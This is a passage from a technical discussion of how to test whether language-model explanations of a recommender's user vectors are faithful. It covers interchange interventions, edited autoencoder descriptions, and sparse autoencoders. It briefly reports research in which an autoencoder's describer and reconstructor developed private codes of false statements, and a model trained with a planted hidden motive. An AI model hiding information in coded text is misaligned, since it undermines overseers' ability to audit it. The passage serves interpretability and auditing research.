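In shop A, let *a* be the customer with a tent and a novel, and *b* the one with a charger and a novel. Copying the first entry of *b*'s vector into *a*'s changes it from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and raises the stove's score from 0 to 2. Exchanging the matching state in a faithful explainer should change its answer from no to yes. Copying only the second entry gives (0, 0), and both models' answers should remain no. The test measures the share of exchanges after which the two models agree. This share should be reported separately for exchanges that change the recommender's answer, since an explainer whose answer never changes would agree on all the others.

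Exchanging the whole user vector would repeat the vector swap. Exchanging one part tests whether the explainer combines the same quantities in the same way as the recommender, but the matching part is hard to find. The language model in RecExplainer has thousands of numbers per token at every layer, and searching enough combinations will turn up one that behaves correctly by accident. The researcher therefore has to choose the match on some pairs of users and test it on others.

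Interchange intervention training removes the search by fixing the match in advance and adding the comparison to the training loss:

$$\sum_{a} \ell\bigl(f(a),\, g(a)\bigr) + \lambda \sum_{a,b} \ell\bigl(f(a;\, s \leftarrow s_b),\; g(a;\, t \leftarrow t_b)\bigr).$$

The first sum is ordinary distillation, and λ sets the weight of the second. Causal proxy models are surrogates trained in a similar way, so that swapping the state reserved for a concept changes the surrogate's output in the same way that changing the concept in the input changes the black box's output. For a recommender, this training would rule out many surrogates that match its outputs for the wrong reasons, and the recommender could stay frozen. But the loss compares only outputs, so it wouldn't ensure that a language model's written reasons are true.

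Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited written descriptions of a model's activations to test whether the edits changed its output. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned rabbits. They replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model then produced odd numbers more often than when they changed its activation in a random direction.

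A similar procedure could test claims about taste, which can't be deleted from a list of item IDs as an item can. A researcher would train a model to reconstruct user vectors from explanations, change "likes camping" to "likes racing games" in an explanation, and add the resulting change in the reconstructed vector, Δ, to the user's original vector. In a recommender that uses an inner product, each item's score then changes by exactly $\Delta^{\top} q_i$. If the claim about camping describes something the recommender uses, scores for tents and stoves should fall and scores for racing games should rise, by more than they do after random changes of the same size to the user's vector.

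Good reconstruction alone would not be enough. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can be sufficient to recover an activation and still be false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) supports this with an audit of a released autoencoder that produced good reconstructions. Replacing a specific claim with a false one made a detectable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. Dingeto considers this a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive.

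In small artificial worlds where Dingeto knew all the facts, the two halves of the autoencoder also developed private codes. In all five standard training runs, the describer wrote false statements that the reconstructor had learned to match to particular activations. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes when they paraphrased or translated descriptions, but a translation preserves a false statement, so it might not expose such a code. Tests that edit explanations to study a recommender should therefore use a reconstructor that wasn't trained with the explainer.

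Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. For a recommender, that would require replacing the deployed system, as joint training does.

### Sparse autoencoders as an independent account

To check a claim about a user vector, it helps to have a description of the vector that doesn't come from the explainer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a long list of directions $d_k$ and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few of them:

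$$z_u \approx c + \sum_k a_k\, d_k .$$

The numbers $a_k$ are mostly zero, and *c* is a constant vector. Researchers label a direction by looking at the inputs for which its $a_k$ is largest. Much of the work on these networks concerns language models, but the arithmetic is more convenient in a recommender that scores items by inner product, because the score splits up in the same way:

$$z_u^{\top} q_i \approx c^{\top} q_i + \sum_k a_k\, \bigl(d_k^{\top} q_i\bigr).$$

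Each term is one direction's contribution to the item's score. Suppose two directions are active for a customer. The first is strongest for people who buy camping gear. It has $a_k$ = 2.0 and an inner product of 0.05 with the stove's vector, so it contributes 0.1. The second is strongest for people who buy phone accessories. It has $a_k$ = 1.5 and an inner product of 0.8, so it contributes 1.2. An explainer that writes "likes camping" has named the most active direction in the customer's vector, but the developer can see that this direction accounts for little of the stove's score.

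The account is itself imperfect, because the sum only approximates the vector and a label such as "phone accessories" is someone's interpretation of a list of customers. A sparse autoencoder can also miss a concept altogether. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their explanations generally agreed well with the directions from a sparse autoencoder, although the explanations were often more specific. But in the model with the planted motive, the sparse autoencoder produced directions for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and none for the motive behind them. If an explainer cites a taste that no direction matches, the developer therefore can't conclude that the explainer invented it. The developer can test whether the score depends on that taste by adding products of that kind to the customer's history and running the recommender again.
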